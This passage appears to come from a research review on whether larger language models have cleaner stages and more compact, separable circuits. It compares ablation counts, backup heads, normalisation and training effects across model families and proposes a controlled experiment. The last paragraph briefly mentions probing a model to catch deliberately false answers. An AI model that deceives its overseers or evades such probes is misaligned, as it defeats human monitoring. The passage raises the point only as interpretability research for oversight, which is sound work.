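Only *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured modularity at several sizes of one model family, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its method sorts neurons and texts into a chosen number of modules, without starting from a list of abilities, so that each module's neurons are especially active on its own texts. Activation modularity is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module, after rescaling to make neurons comparable. With ten modules and k-means, a standard clustering method, the score was 0.64 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.75 for the 3-billion and 0.64 for the 7-billion. The 3-billion-parameter model also scored highest with five, 15 or 20 modules.

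These scores show no steady trend, but they are a weak test of property (c). The method assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so the modules can't overlap in any model. The scores also measure which neurons are active together, not what happens when they are removed.

The size of the shared core doesn't change consistently with scale either. Ji and colleagues found 387 keystone neurons in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 126 in the 8-billion-parameter version. In Qwen2.5 the number rose from 57 at 0.5 billion parameters to 966 at 7 billion, and in Llama 3 it rose only from 22 at 1 billion to 30 at 8 billion.

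## Do circuits become more compact or more spread out?

Property (d), compact circuits, is about how many components a single behaviour needs. An ability that depended on thousands of components would be hard to understand even if no other ability used them. Researchers can count the components by removing them until the behaviour fails, or by looking for the smallest set that preserves most of the behaviour when they disable everything else.

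The two counts can differ widely. Suppose ten heads form a chain in which each needs the output of the one before. Removing any one head breaks the behaviour, so the removal count is 1, but the behaviour needs all ten, so the smallest sufficient set has 10. If the ten heads instead do the same job in parallel and any one is enough, the removal count is 10 and the smallest sufficient set has 1.

### Counting removals in Pythia and Qwen2.5

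Venkatesh used removal counts to compare three sizes of Pythia with three of Qwen2.5, removing the most important heads first until performance had fallen by 80%. There were three tasks:

- **Names:** the model names the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the mango. Performance is the margin between the logits of the two names.
- **Induction:** a sequence of random tokens contains A followed by B, and later A again, so the model should predict B. Performance is how far its loss is below chance.
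- **Factual recall:** the model completes 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it knew, and again on the facts that all three models in its family knew.

| Model | Attention heads | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 144 | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 | 135 |
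| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia's circuits don't consistently spread out as the models get larger. The number of heads used for induction rises, but only two models can be compared. For factual recall, the number falls from 135 to 4 when each model is measured on the facts it gets right, but falls and then rises on the facts that all three get right. The 135 heads are nearly all of the smallest model's 144, so they hardly amount to a distinct circuit.

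The differences between the families are much larger. At about 1.5 billion parameters, the count for induction is 22 in Pythia and 6 in Qwen2.5, and the count for shared facts is 50 in Pythia and 1 in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh argues from this contrast that architecture matters more than size.

The name task is the weakest of the three tests because the models barely solve it. Pythia 6.9B has an average margin of 0.55, so the right name is only about 1.7 times as probable as the wrong one. On a similar test, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a margin of 2.57 for the smallest GPT-2, which makes the right name 13 times as probable. A small disturbance can remove 80% of a small margin, so low counts on this task are weak evidence of compact circuits.

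### What does one removal switch off?

Venkatesh's explanation for the difference is grouped-query attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. The better they match, the more weight the head gives to that earlier token's value vector:

head output = sum over earlier tokens of (weight × value vector)

In Pythia, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory when the model is running. Each set serves seven query heads in the 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models and six in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

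If a researcher sets the shared values to zero, every query head in the group outputs zero. Venkatesh describes the paper's ablations this way, and the list of the most important heads fits. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the five highest-scoring heads for the name task are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which share one set of values. In each of the other two Qwen models, the top five are also neighbours that share one set. We would expect this pattern if each ablation zeroed the same values under a different head's number, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if Venkatesh had switched off query heads separately.

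We can therefore recount the results in query heads, assuming that Venkatesh used the same ablation for all three tasks:

| Task | Pythia, from smallest to largest | Qwen2.5, removals | Qwen2.5, query heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Induction | none, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 | 14, 12–36, 14–42 |
| Facts the whole family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |

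The induction figures are ranges because some of the six removals may have hit the same group twice. By this count, Qwen2.5's circuits are no more compact than Pythia's for names and may be no more compact for induction. The gap remains large for facts that the whole family gets right.

The recount gives upper limits, since one query head in each group might account for the group's entire effect. A fairer comparison would require switching off the outputs of single query heads in Qwen2.5, or removing six or seven heads at a time from one layer of Pythia.

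### Damage to the first layer

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. Lad and colleagues found that changing a model's first layer severely damages its predictions in general. A head in that layer whose removal ruins factual recall may therefore supply something that all later processing needs, rather than something specific to facts.

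One sign of this in Venkatesh's results is that, in both of these models, the top head for facts shares its values with the top five heads for names, although the tasks have little in common. As a control, Venkatesh removed randomly chosen heads from middle layers, which did no harm, but this shows only that the middle heads are less important than the one in the first layer. Measuring how well the model still predicts ordinary text without that first-layer head would show whether the damage is specific to the task.

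The evidence for a single bottleneck in layer 0 is also unclear. According to the paper's text, removing one shared head there lowers accuracy on facts by 97.2% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 92.8% in the 7-billion one, but in the table these figures are for removing every attention head in the layer. General damage to the model would also explain why Qwen2.5's most important heads stayed the same for easy and hard facts, because a model that can't process its input will fail on both.

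Venkatesh also reports that factual recall in Qwen2.5 abruptly collapses into a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The paper is inconsistent about how many removals the smallest model needs. One passage gives eight, which would make this a clear case of a circuit becoming more compact with scale. The results table and another passage give one for all three models, in which case only the bottleneck's location changes, from layer 4 to layer 0.

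Venkatesh concedes that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training recipes, so isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models with and without it. The prompts for factual recall differed too, since Pythia completed plain sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. Other designs that share keys and values may have similar effects. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that in a model that computes keys and values from one compressed vector, induction heads gathered in a single layer.

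### How large is an induction circuit?

Other measurements of induction in models without shared values give very different counts. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) selected heads that give the token after the earlier A at least 50 times as much attention as they would if they attended evenly to all tokens. Switching off these heads together destroyed the ability in every model tested, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers had little effect. The circuits had three to six heads in models from 51 million to 1 billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, three heads accounted for 94% of the effect, whereas Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads from Pythia 1.4B.

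The papers' different measures of performance could explain much of this difference. Xu counts how often the model's top prediction is right, while Venkatesh uses the loss. Suppose that after an ablation the right token has a probability of 5% and a wrong one has 6%. Accuracy on that sequence is zero, but the loss is 3.0, far below the 10.8 expected from guessing among 50,000 tokens. A few removals can therefore bring accuracy to zero long before the loss approaches chance. Xu's billion-parameter models also had little accuracy to lose, because they got only 1 to 5% of the sequences right before any ablation.

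*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how much a circuit's size can depend on its definition. Removing the five heads with the strongest induction pattern destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that models get from repeated text. The paper also groups heads into communities, and in Pythia 2.8B the one associated with induction contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing all 443 eliminated the benefit but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, making the correct token about 120 times less probable. Almost no behaviour would survive that, so the 443 heads are not a circuit for induction in any useful sense.

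### Finding the smallest sufficient set

In earlier studies, researchers mostly looked for components that are enough to produce a behaviour. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, when most such work used models hundreds of times smaller. They studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions did no better than chance at this, so there was no circuit in a smaller model to compare with Chinchilla's.

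Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each head and MLP directly raises the logit of the correct answer's letter. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When they replaced the activations of all 45 components with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that question's letter. The 32 heads are only 0.6% of all the heads, so this final part of the circuit is compact, but the count leaves out the earlier components that determine which answer is correct.

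The circuit was compact but still hard to understand. Some of its heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the vectors these heads use to select a letter, going from 128 dimensions to three without loss of performance, and proposed that the three dimensions encode an answer's position in the list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three-dimensional version had only a third to a half of the expected effect. The heads seem to combine a general representation of position with something specific to those four letters.

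Tigges, Hanna and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of circuits across model sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four simple tasks, including the name task and verb agreement. They repeated the search at many points in training.

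The models with 160 million or more parameters solved the name task in much the same way. Some heads identify the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Heads sometimes lost their role during training and others took it over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. This is good evidence for property (e), the same organisation across cases, at least for an easy task within one model family.

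The number of components in the circuits increased with model size. The correlation was 0.6 for choosing a pronoun's gender, 0.72 for both names and verb agreement, and 0.9 for completing a year that must be later than another. With only six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so only the last of these four correlations is. Tigges and colleagues also compared the number of components rather than their share of the model.

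Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured that share for a copying task similar to induction. They counted connections between components in five Pythia models and removed each connection whose loss changed the output by less than a threshold. The absolute numbers below follow from the shares:

| Parameters | Connections in the model | Share kept | Connections kept | Removal threshold |
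|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 | 0.0016 |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,400 | 0.0006 |
| 410 million | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,500 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 900 | 0.0016 |
| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,300 | 0.0006 |

The circuit takes up 31% of the smallest model and 3% of the largest, but this share mostly follows the number of possible connections. For example, the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million-parameter one, and its circuit takes up a larger share.

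The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models allow a better comparison because they have the same number of layers and heads and differ only in width. The wider model's circuit is about a third smaller, but the choice of threshold, rather than width, could account for the whole difference. Makou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model, and the wider model's was one step looser. They report that moving the threshold by one step changes a circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

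Their work also casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single circuit for each task. They ran the search three times on different tokens of similar frequency. Two circuits from the same model shared 79% of their combined connections at 70 million parameters, but only 38% at 1.4 billion. The circuits still did the same job. Connections that appeared only for rare tokens helped almost as much with common ones, and above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Larger models therefore seem to have more sets of connections that can do the same task, and the search picks among them partly by chance. This variation may also affect the counts that Tigges and colleagues reported.

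### Backup components

Interchangeable parts make removal counts hard to interpret, as the name task in the smallest GPT-2 illustrates. Three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. When they removed the three heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

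An 80% loss in this model requires reducing the margin by about 2.06. The three main heads account for only 0.28 of that, so backup heads have to be counted too. The result would suggest a diffuse circuit, even though three heads do most of the copying in the intact model.

Ranking heads by their effects in the intact model adds to the problem, because a backup that is hardly active there looks like an irrelevant head. If we pick one of the eight backups and one other head at random, their individual ablation effects rank the backup higher only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Removing heads in this order would therefore remove many irrelevant heads before reaching all the backups. Gong and colleagues raised the 60% to 94% by measuring how much each head's effect grows once the main heads are gone.

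Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families and of several sizes compensated when single attention heads were removed on ordinary text. The compensation rarely restored the whole effect, and on some prompts it exceeded what was lost. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales what remains in the residual stream, so not all of it requires dedicated backup heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from heads that already counteract the main ones in the intact model, and that the amount depends on whether the researcher replaces an output with zero or with its average.

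Lieberum and colleagues had already suspected that backups were distorting their results in Chinchilla, where a component's direct effect on the answer poorly predicted what happened when they replaced its output.

### Do larger models have more substitutes?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, tested whether heads become easier to replace as models grow, which would inflate removal counts. They switched off one attention head, then strengthened or weakened another head in the same layer to repair as much of the damage as possible:

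substitutability = 1 − (damage after the best adjustment / damage without it)

If switching off a head changes the model's predictions by 0.010 and adjusting another reduces the change to 0.006, the substitutability is 0.4. Chen and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of heads in a layer that could stand in for all the others to a set standard. On 32 texts, at about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the depth, the averages for Qwen2.5 were:

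| Parameters | Best substitute in the layer | Better of two candidates | Share of heads needed to cover the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.27 | 0.16 | 95% |
| 3 billion | 0.32 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.22 | 82% |
| 14 billion | 0.44 | 0.27 | 70% |

The best substitute for a head improves with scale even when each head has only two candidates, so the larger number of heads per layer in larger models does not fully explain the trend. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the number of heads in a layer rises from 12 to 28. The number needed to cover the layer doubles from about 11.5 to 23, while the number that others can replace grows about tenfold, from about 0.5 to 5.

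Grouped-query attention is unlikely to explain this trend. Heads that share values may be easier to substitute for one another, but the groups grow only from six heads to seven between these two models. Chen and colleagues also switched off the outputs of individual query heads, which avoids the counting problem in Venkatesh's results. But their test does not show that the model compensates by itself, because they chose the adjustment.

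They also trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the same data. Doubling the width from 576 to 1,152 raised the average score of the best substitute from 0.19 to 0.25. Doubling the number of layers from 9 to 18 did not raise the score, although the deeper models predicted text better. This suggests that width, unlike depth, adds substitutes, at least within a layer.

But the wider models also had more heads, 18 instead of 9, because Chen and colleagues kept the size of each head fixed. In another experiment, they kept the model at 124 million parameters and split its attention into more, smaller heads. Going from 12 heads to 24 raised the score from 0.21 to 0.26, about as much as widening the model from 768 to 1,152. The rise with width may therefore come from having more heads. Widening each head while keeping the number of heads fixed would separate the two effects.

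## Is size the cause, or training data, architecture and skill?

Hardly any of the comparisons so far change only size. A larger model usually also differs from a smaller one in its shape, how much it has learned and how its developer trained it. Any of these differences could affect how cleanly a model's computation is divided.

### The capacity argument

Ng's explanation is that bigger models have more space. The fuller version of this argument starts from superposition. When features share dimensions, each adds noise to the others. Suppose features lie along random directions in a stream of width d, and k others are active, each with strength 1. Reading one feature from the stream then picks up an error of about:

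typical error = √(k / d)

With 50 other features active, the error is about 0.32 at a width of 500 and 0.10 at 5,000. A narrow model has to suppress this noise or leave out some rare features, while a wide one has room for separate parts to handle them. Width should therefore reduce interference between stages, property (b), and sharing between abilities, property (c). Depth should matter less, because extra layers don't widen the stream.

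But the noise falls as width increases even if features still share neurons, so the formula also supports the earlier objection that a larger model has less need for separate parts.

The closest thing to a controlled test is the set of small GPT-2-style models that Chen and colleagues trained on the same data. The narrowest model needed about 8.8 of its 9 heads per layer to cover the work of the whole layer, and the widest needed 17.1 of its 18. By that standard, about eight of the nine added heads did something the others couldn't take over. Heads in the wider models had better substitutes, which seems to count against the capacity argument, but the extra width still added many heads that are hard to replace. The test doesn't show whether each of them serves a single ability.

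### Structure from the training data

A model might also develop stages because its training data is easiest to predict that way. Jack Parley tests this idea in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, using an artificial language simple enough that the best possible predictions can be calculated.

Each sentence grows from one symbol in three rounds. In each round, every symbol turns into two or three new ones, so a finished sentence has 8 to 27 tokens. The model has to predict the last token from all the others. In one training set, symbols always turn into three, so position alone determines which tokens belong together. In the other, two and three are equally likely, which allows 1,872 structures, and the model has to infer which one each sentence has.

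Ordinary language poses the same problem. The verb after "The label on the bottles" should be "was", because it agrees with "label" and not with the nearer noun, "bottles", and only the structure of the phrase shows this. The best method for such data is the inside-outside algorithm, which makes two passes. The inside pass combines tokens into larger and larger phrases, including some that fit locally but are wrong. The outside pass works back from the whole sentence to the missing token, using context to rule out the wrong phrases.

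Models trained on the variable structures developed an encoder-decoder arrangement that resembles these two passes. In both a 6-layer and a 12-layer model, probes could read the most abstract symbol from about the middle layer onwards, and the second half of the layers gradually refined the prediction. A 3-layer model trained on the fixed structure handled one level of the grammar per layer. After each layer, a probe could make the best prediction possible with the levels covered so far, so the model had no separate output half.

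This suggests that the two halves develop because resolving the ambiguity in the data takes two passes. Size seems to matter little. The 12-layer model is half as wide as the 6-layer one and has about half as many parameters in its layers, yet the boundary is at the same relative depth and both models learned at almost the same pace. But a minimum depth seems necessary, since Parley's 3-layer models did not fully learn the variable structures, even when they were made much wider.

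Parley uses the fixed structure only with 3-layer models and the variable structure only with 6- and 12-layer models, so depth could explain part of the contrast. Training a 6-layer model on the fixed structure would settle this and take little compute.

If the same holds for real language, two models trained on the same text should develop similar stages once both have learned its structure. A small model might look less organised only because it has learned less of that structure.

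### Skill

A model that can't do a task has no circuit for that task, as with GPT-2 on reasoning and the smaller versions of Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. The lack of a clean circuit in these cases is not evidence about how a small model organises the things it can do.

Comparing models at equal accuracy or equal loss separates the effect of size from that of skill. Suppose a small model gets 60% of a set of problems right and scores 0.2 on some measure of separation, while a large one gets 90% right and scores 0.5. An earlier checkpoint of the large model might also get 60% right. If that checkpoint scores 0.2 on separation, the difference between the finished models comes from skill, but if it scores 0.5, size has an effect of its own.

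In the first case, size could still be an indirect cause, if it made the large model more skilled and greater skill made the model more separated. That would be enough to predict that future large models will be cleaner, but it would not support Ng's explanation that the extra space itself makes the difference. A small model with enough training could then become just as clean.

The difficulty of the test may also affect how divided a model looks. *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026; also titled *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*) sorted attention heads into those that combine information and those that mostly preserve it. In a plot of the heads, the two kinds were mixed together on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, but formed two distinct groups on the hard part. If this is a general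 pattern, giving every model the same test could hide an effect of size, because the test is easier for larger models and so makes them look less divided.

### Normalisation and the curse of depth

The place where a model normalises its residual stream affects which layers appear to do the work. If h is the stream and f is what a layer computes, the two main designs are:

- pre-norm: next state = h + f(norm(h))
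- post-norm: next state = norm(h + f(h))

Most current models use pre-norm because it makes deep models easier to train. Its drawback is that the stream keeps growing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation of this growth. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is L. The next layer's addition is then only about 1/√L as long as the stream, or 50% after 4 layers, 20% after 25 and 10% after 100. In a simplified 384-layer network from *Transforming Rank* (2026), the typical size of the stream's entries reached about 14.5 with pre-norm but stayed at 1.00 when the network rescaled the stream after each addition.

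In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak contribution of late layers to this growth. They trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied normalisation. In the pre-norm model, late layers changed the stream little, and removing almost any layer after the first hardly lowered accuracy. In the post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable and the late ones essential. The models were the same size, so which layers were dispensable depended on the design.

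This complicates comparisons with older studies. BERT uses post-norm, and Sun and colleagues found that its larger version also depends more on its late layers. Tenney and colleagues therefore found stages in a model that relies more on its late layers, whereas the recent models with stages rely more on their early ones.

They also report that larger models can lose more layers without much harm. That is what we would expect if residual growth weakens late layers, because larger models usually have more of them. To separate depth from width, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained four pre-norm models that differed only in depth. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with the best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%:

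| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 million | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding 20 layers produced only six more effective layers. But the fixed threshold exaggerates the problem, because if a deeper model divided its work evenly, each layer would do a smaller share, and fewer would pass a 10% test even if none were idle. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, since the text gives the 12-layer model a usefulness score of 0.75 but the table counts all 12 layers as effective.

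Residual growth may not be the whole explanation either. Sun and colleagues proposed countering it by dividing each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's number. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model used its late layers less than the standard version did, and its loss was no lower. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that poor use of depth comes from adding layer outputs together at all, so rescaling them would not be enough.

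The depth at which models stop improving also varies with their architecture. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers, while the paper's own design, which widens the residual stream, kept improving almost steadily up to 512.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many recent models, called mixture-of-experts models, have layers divided into experts, like those of Switch Transformer. Muhtar and colleagues compared one such model, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token, with an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. The share of effective layers was 0.94 in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.81 in the ordinary one, which would be 15 and 13 layers out of 16. Swapping pairs of layers raised the loss by an average of 61% in the mixture-of-experts model and 51% in the ordinary one, so the mixture-of-experts model's layers were less interchangeable.

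It isn't clear whether this counts as an effect of size, because the two models do similar amounts of computation per token but one has seven times as many parameters. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in Ng's multilingual test, uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so measured by computation per token it is smaller than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), developers also usually enlarge ordinary models by making them deeper and mixture-of-experts models by making them wider. A trend across a collection that mixes the two kinds could therefore reflect greater depth or greater width.

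### Training recipes

Kapl and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training alone can change a model's organisation. Their standard model had 24 layers from the start. They grew two others from 4 layers to 24 during training by repeatedly inserting copies of four middle layers. All three ended with 1.7 billion parameters, the same architecture and almost the same loss, between 1.96 and 1.97.

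Their internal organisation was very different. On a small reasoning task, the standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown ones kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also developed repeating blocks of four layers, in which each position had a different role. For example, the third layer of a block drew on the output of nearly all earlier layers. In one of the grown models, swapping two neighbouring blocks did little harm, but reversing four layers that straddled a block boundary did a lot. These boundaries are sharper than anything comparable in the standard model. However, the blocks seem to repeat similar work, so they are not stages like Ng's.

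The same experiment shows why matching models on loss is not enough. The standard model solved 13.8% of maths word problems, and the better of the two grown models solved 18.6%. Researchers who matched these models only on loss would have mistaken a difference in skill for a difference in organisation.

More common choices also matter. When Muhtar and colleagues raised weight decay from 0 to 0.1 in their 1.2-billion-parameter models, the average damage from swapping layers rose from 41% to 52% of the loss. That increase is about as large as the difference between the ordinary and mixture-of-experts models. Such choices can also interact with the architecture. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) found that pre-norm and post-norm performed almost equally well under ordinary training, but post-norm did better when layers were added during training.

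Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's output probabilities. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B, the small model in Bogdan's comparison, by removing parts of an 8-billion-parameter model and then training what remained partly on the outputs of that model and a 70-billion-parameter one. Some of its internal organisation may therefore come from a larger model, in which case distillation could make the effect of size look smaller than it is. Distillation could also make the effect look larger, if the small model learns to match the larger model's outputs through shortcuts. Training two small models of the same shape, one on ordinary text and one on a larger model's outputs, would show which effect is stronger.

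Post-training also matters. Hu and colleagues found that effective depth differed more among three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 than among models of different sizes.

### Differences between families

Model families differ in most of these factors at once. Zhang and colleagues found that the heads that combine information form a fairly clear middle stage in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, from layer 11 to layer 23. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, these heads alternate with the other kind through the middle layers. Gemma 3 12B is larger than either and should have had the clearest stage if size were the main cause, but its pattern is the broadest and least regular. It was also the only one of the three with post-training, so the contrast may not come from the family's design.

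Within Qwen3, the middle stage is broader and has more gradual boundaries in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the 4-billion one, which favours stretching over sharpening. The stage also begins earlier in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model having fewer layers, but both models have 36 layers. They judged all these patterns by eye, so small differences between models mean little.

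*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also found that its measure of redundancy between layers varies by model family, and differs between OLMo 2 and Pythia. OLMo 2 normalises what each layer adds to the residual stream, while Pythia normalises what each layer reads from it, but the two also differ in their training data. The paper concludes that researchers need to vary the architecture on its own before making causal claims.

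### What varies within Pythia

Pythia looks like the ideal family for isolating size, because all its models saw the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. But equal amounts of data mean very unequal training relative to size:

- 70 million parameters: 300 billion / 70 million = about 4,300 tokens per parameter
- 6.9 billion parameters: 300 billion / 6.9 billion = about 43 tokens per parameter

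The contrast is even larger if we count only the parameters in the layers. About 51 million of the smallest model's parameters convert tokens into vectors and back. That leaves 19 million in the layers, with about 16,000 training tokens for each of those parameters.

This affects how to interpret Xu's finding that the narrower Pythia models lost their late layers' alignment with the output while the wider ones kept it. Xu attributed the loss to limited capacity. But the models that lost the alignment had all seen more than 700 tokens per parameter, and those that kept it had seen about 300 or fewer, so long training relative to size would explain the results equally well. The 410-million-parameter model's public checkpoints could help decide between the two explanations. If that model had already started to lose the alignment at about 120 billion tokens, or 300 per parameter, width would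 be the better explanation.

Width and depth also mostly rise together in Pythia. Useful exceptions include the pairs of models with equal depth, and the 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter models, which have the same width but different depths. But the smaller of these two has 8 heads per layer and the larger has 16, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the number of heads can matter by itself.

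Comparing checkpoints at equal loss would help account for differences in skill, but it could mean comparing a fully trained small model with a partly trained large one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model matches the smallest model's final loss early in its own training, when its organisation may still be forming. A fair study would compare models both at equal loss and at the end of training.

### An experiment that would isolate size

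A controlled test would vary width and depth separately. One possible design has three widths (1,024, 2,048 and 4,096) and three depths (12, 24 and 48 layers), which makes nine shapes. The number of parameters in a standard model's layers is roughly:

parameters = 12 × depth × width²

The nine models would range from about 150 million to 9.7 billion parameters. The grid would include pairs of models with the same size but different shapes. For example, a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,024 has about 600 million parameters, and so does one with 12 layers and a width of 2,048. If the cleanness of the division depends only on the number of parameters, it should be the same in both models.

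All the models would need the same data, tokenizer and normalisation, with no distillation. Researchers would have to tune the learning rate for each shape, since a rate that suits a narrow model may train a wide one badly. Three runs per shape, with different random starting weights, would show how much results vary by chance. They would then measure all five properties, each against a baseline:

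| Property | Measurement | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Sharp boundaries | Share of the depth over which layers switch from erasing to strengthening | The same measurement in untrained models |
| (b) Little interference | Effect of skipping a layer on later layers in the same stage and in other stages | Stage boundaries placed at random |
| (c) Separate abilities | Accuracy lost on each ability after ablating the neurons for another | Random neurons from the same layers |
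| (d) Compact circuits | Number and share of heads a task needs, with backups included | Random heads from the same layers |
| (e) Consistency | Similarity between runs of the same shape and between shapes | Shuffled texts, to correct for the width bias of similarity scores |

For (c) and (d), the tests should include only problems that every model can solve. The researchers would also need to retrain the model with the middle shape (24 layers and a width of 2,048), changing one other possible cause at a time, such as where normalisation is placed, the training text or whether distillation is used. If moving the normalisation step changes a measure more than increasing the size from 150 million to 9.7 billion parameters does, architecture matters more than size for that property.

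Nobody has run such an experiment. Chen and colleagues varied width and depth separately, but they studied only attention heads, in models of up to 250 million parameters. Training each shape in the full grid three times would take 27 runs, three of them with nearly 10 billion parameters. Halving every width would reduce the largest model to 2.4 billion parameters and still leave a 64-fold range of sizes.

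If the two 600-million-parameter models differ in how cleanly their computation is divided, and each resembles other models of the same width, then width is the cause and the capacity argument gains support. If differences between sizes disappear when the models have equal loss and can solve the same problems, then size has its effect by making models more skilled, and a sufficiently well-trained small model should be as cleanly divided as a large one.

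## Would cleaner stages make large models easier to interpret?

If large models have cleaner stages than small ones, they might also be easier to understand. An early version of this hope appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The post is Hubinger's interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and includes a curve that plots models' interpretability against their capability.

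The interpretability curve starts high, because anybody can read the coefficients of a very simple model such as a linear regression. Olah thought it then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on "confused concepts" that only roughly track the real ones. More capable models have room for crisper concepts, so the curve rises until about human level. It then falls again as models move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. Hubinger doubted this second decline and thought that an overseer with more than ordinary human abilities might still be able to understand the models.

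Olah's evidence came from image recognition, where the newer network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah's explanation, like Ng's, is that extra capacity removes confusion, but Olah was describing concepts and Ng was describing stages. Clean stages help a researcher find which part of a model does a job, and crisp concepts help with the next task, working out what that part computes. Success at the first task doesn't guarantee success at the second. In Chinchilla, for example, researchers traced the choice of a multiple-choice letter to 32 attention heads but couldn't fully explain what those heads represent.

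### What clean stages would offer

If every model in a family had three sharply bounded stages at the same relative depths, a researcher who found the start of the output stage in a 1-billion-parameter model would know roughly where to look for it in a 70-billion-parameter one. They could then do most of the exploratory work on the smaller model. Layers at the same relative depth match in two Qwen2.5 models, which suggests that this already works to some extent.

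Cleaner stages would also give researchers fewer layers to search. Someone studying how a model solves equations could skip the layers that only assemble words or choose the format of the answer. A developer trying to catch deliberately false answers could place a probe at the end of the reasoning stage, when the conclusion is complete but the model hasn't yet turned it into words. If the stages overlapped, part of the conclusion might form in layers after the probe.

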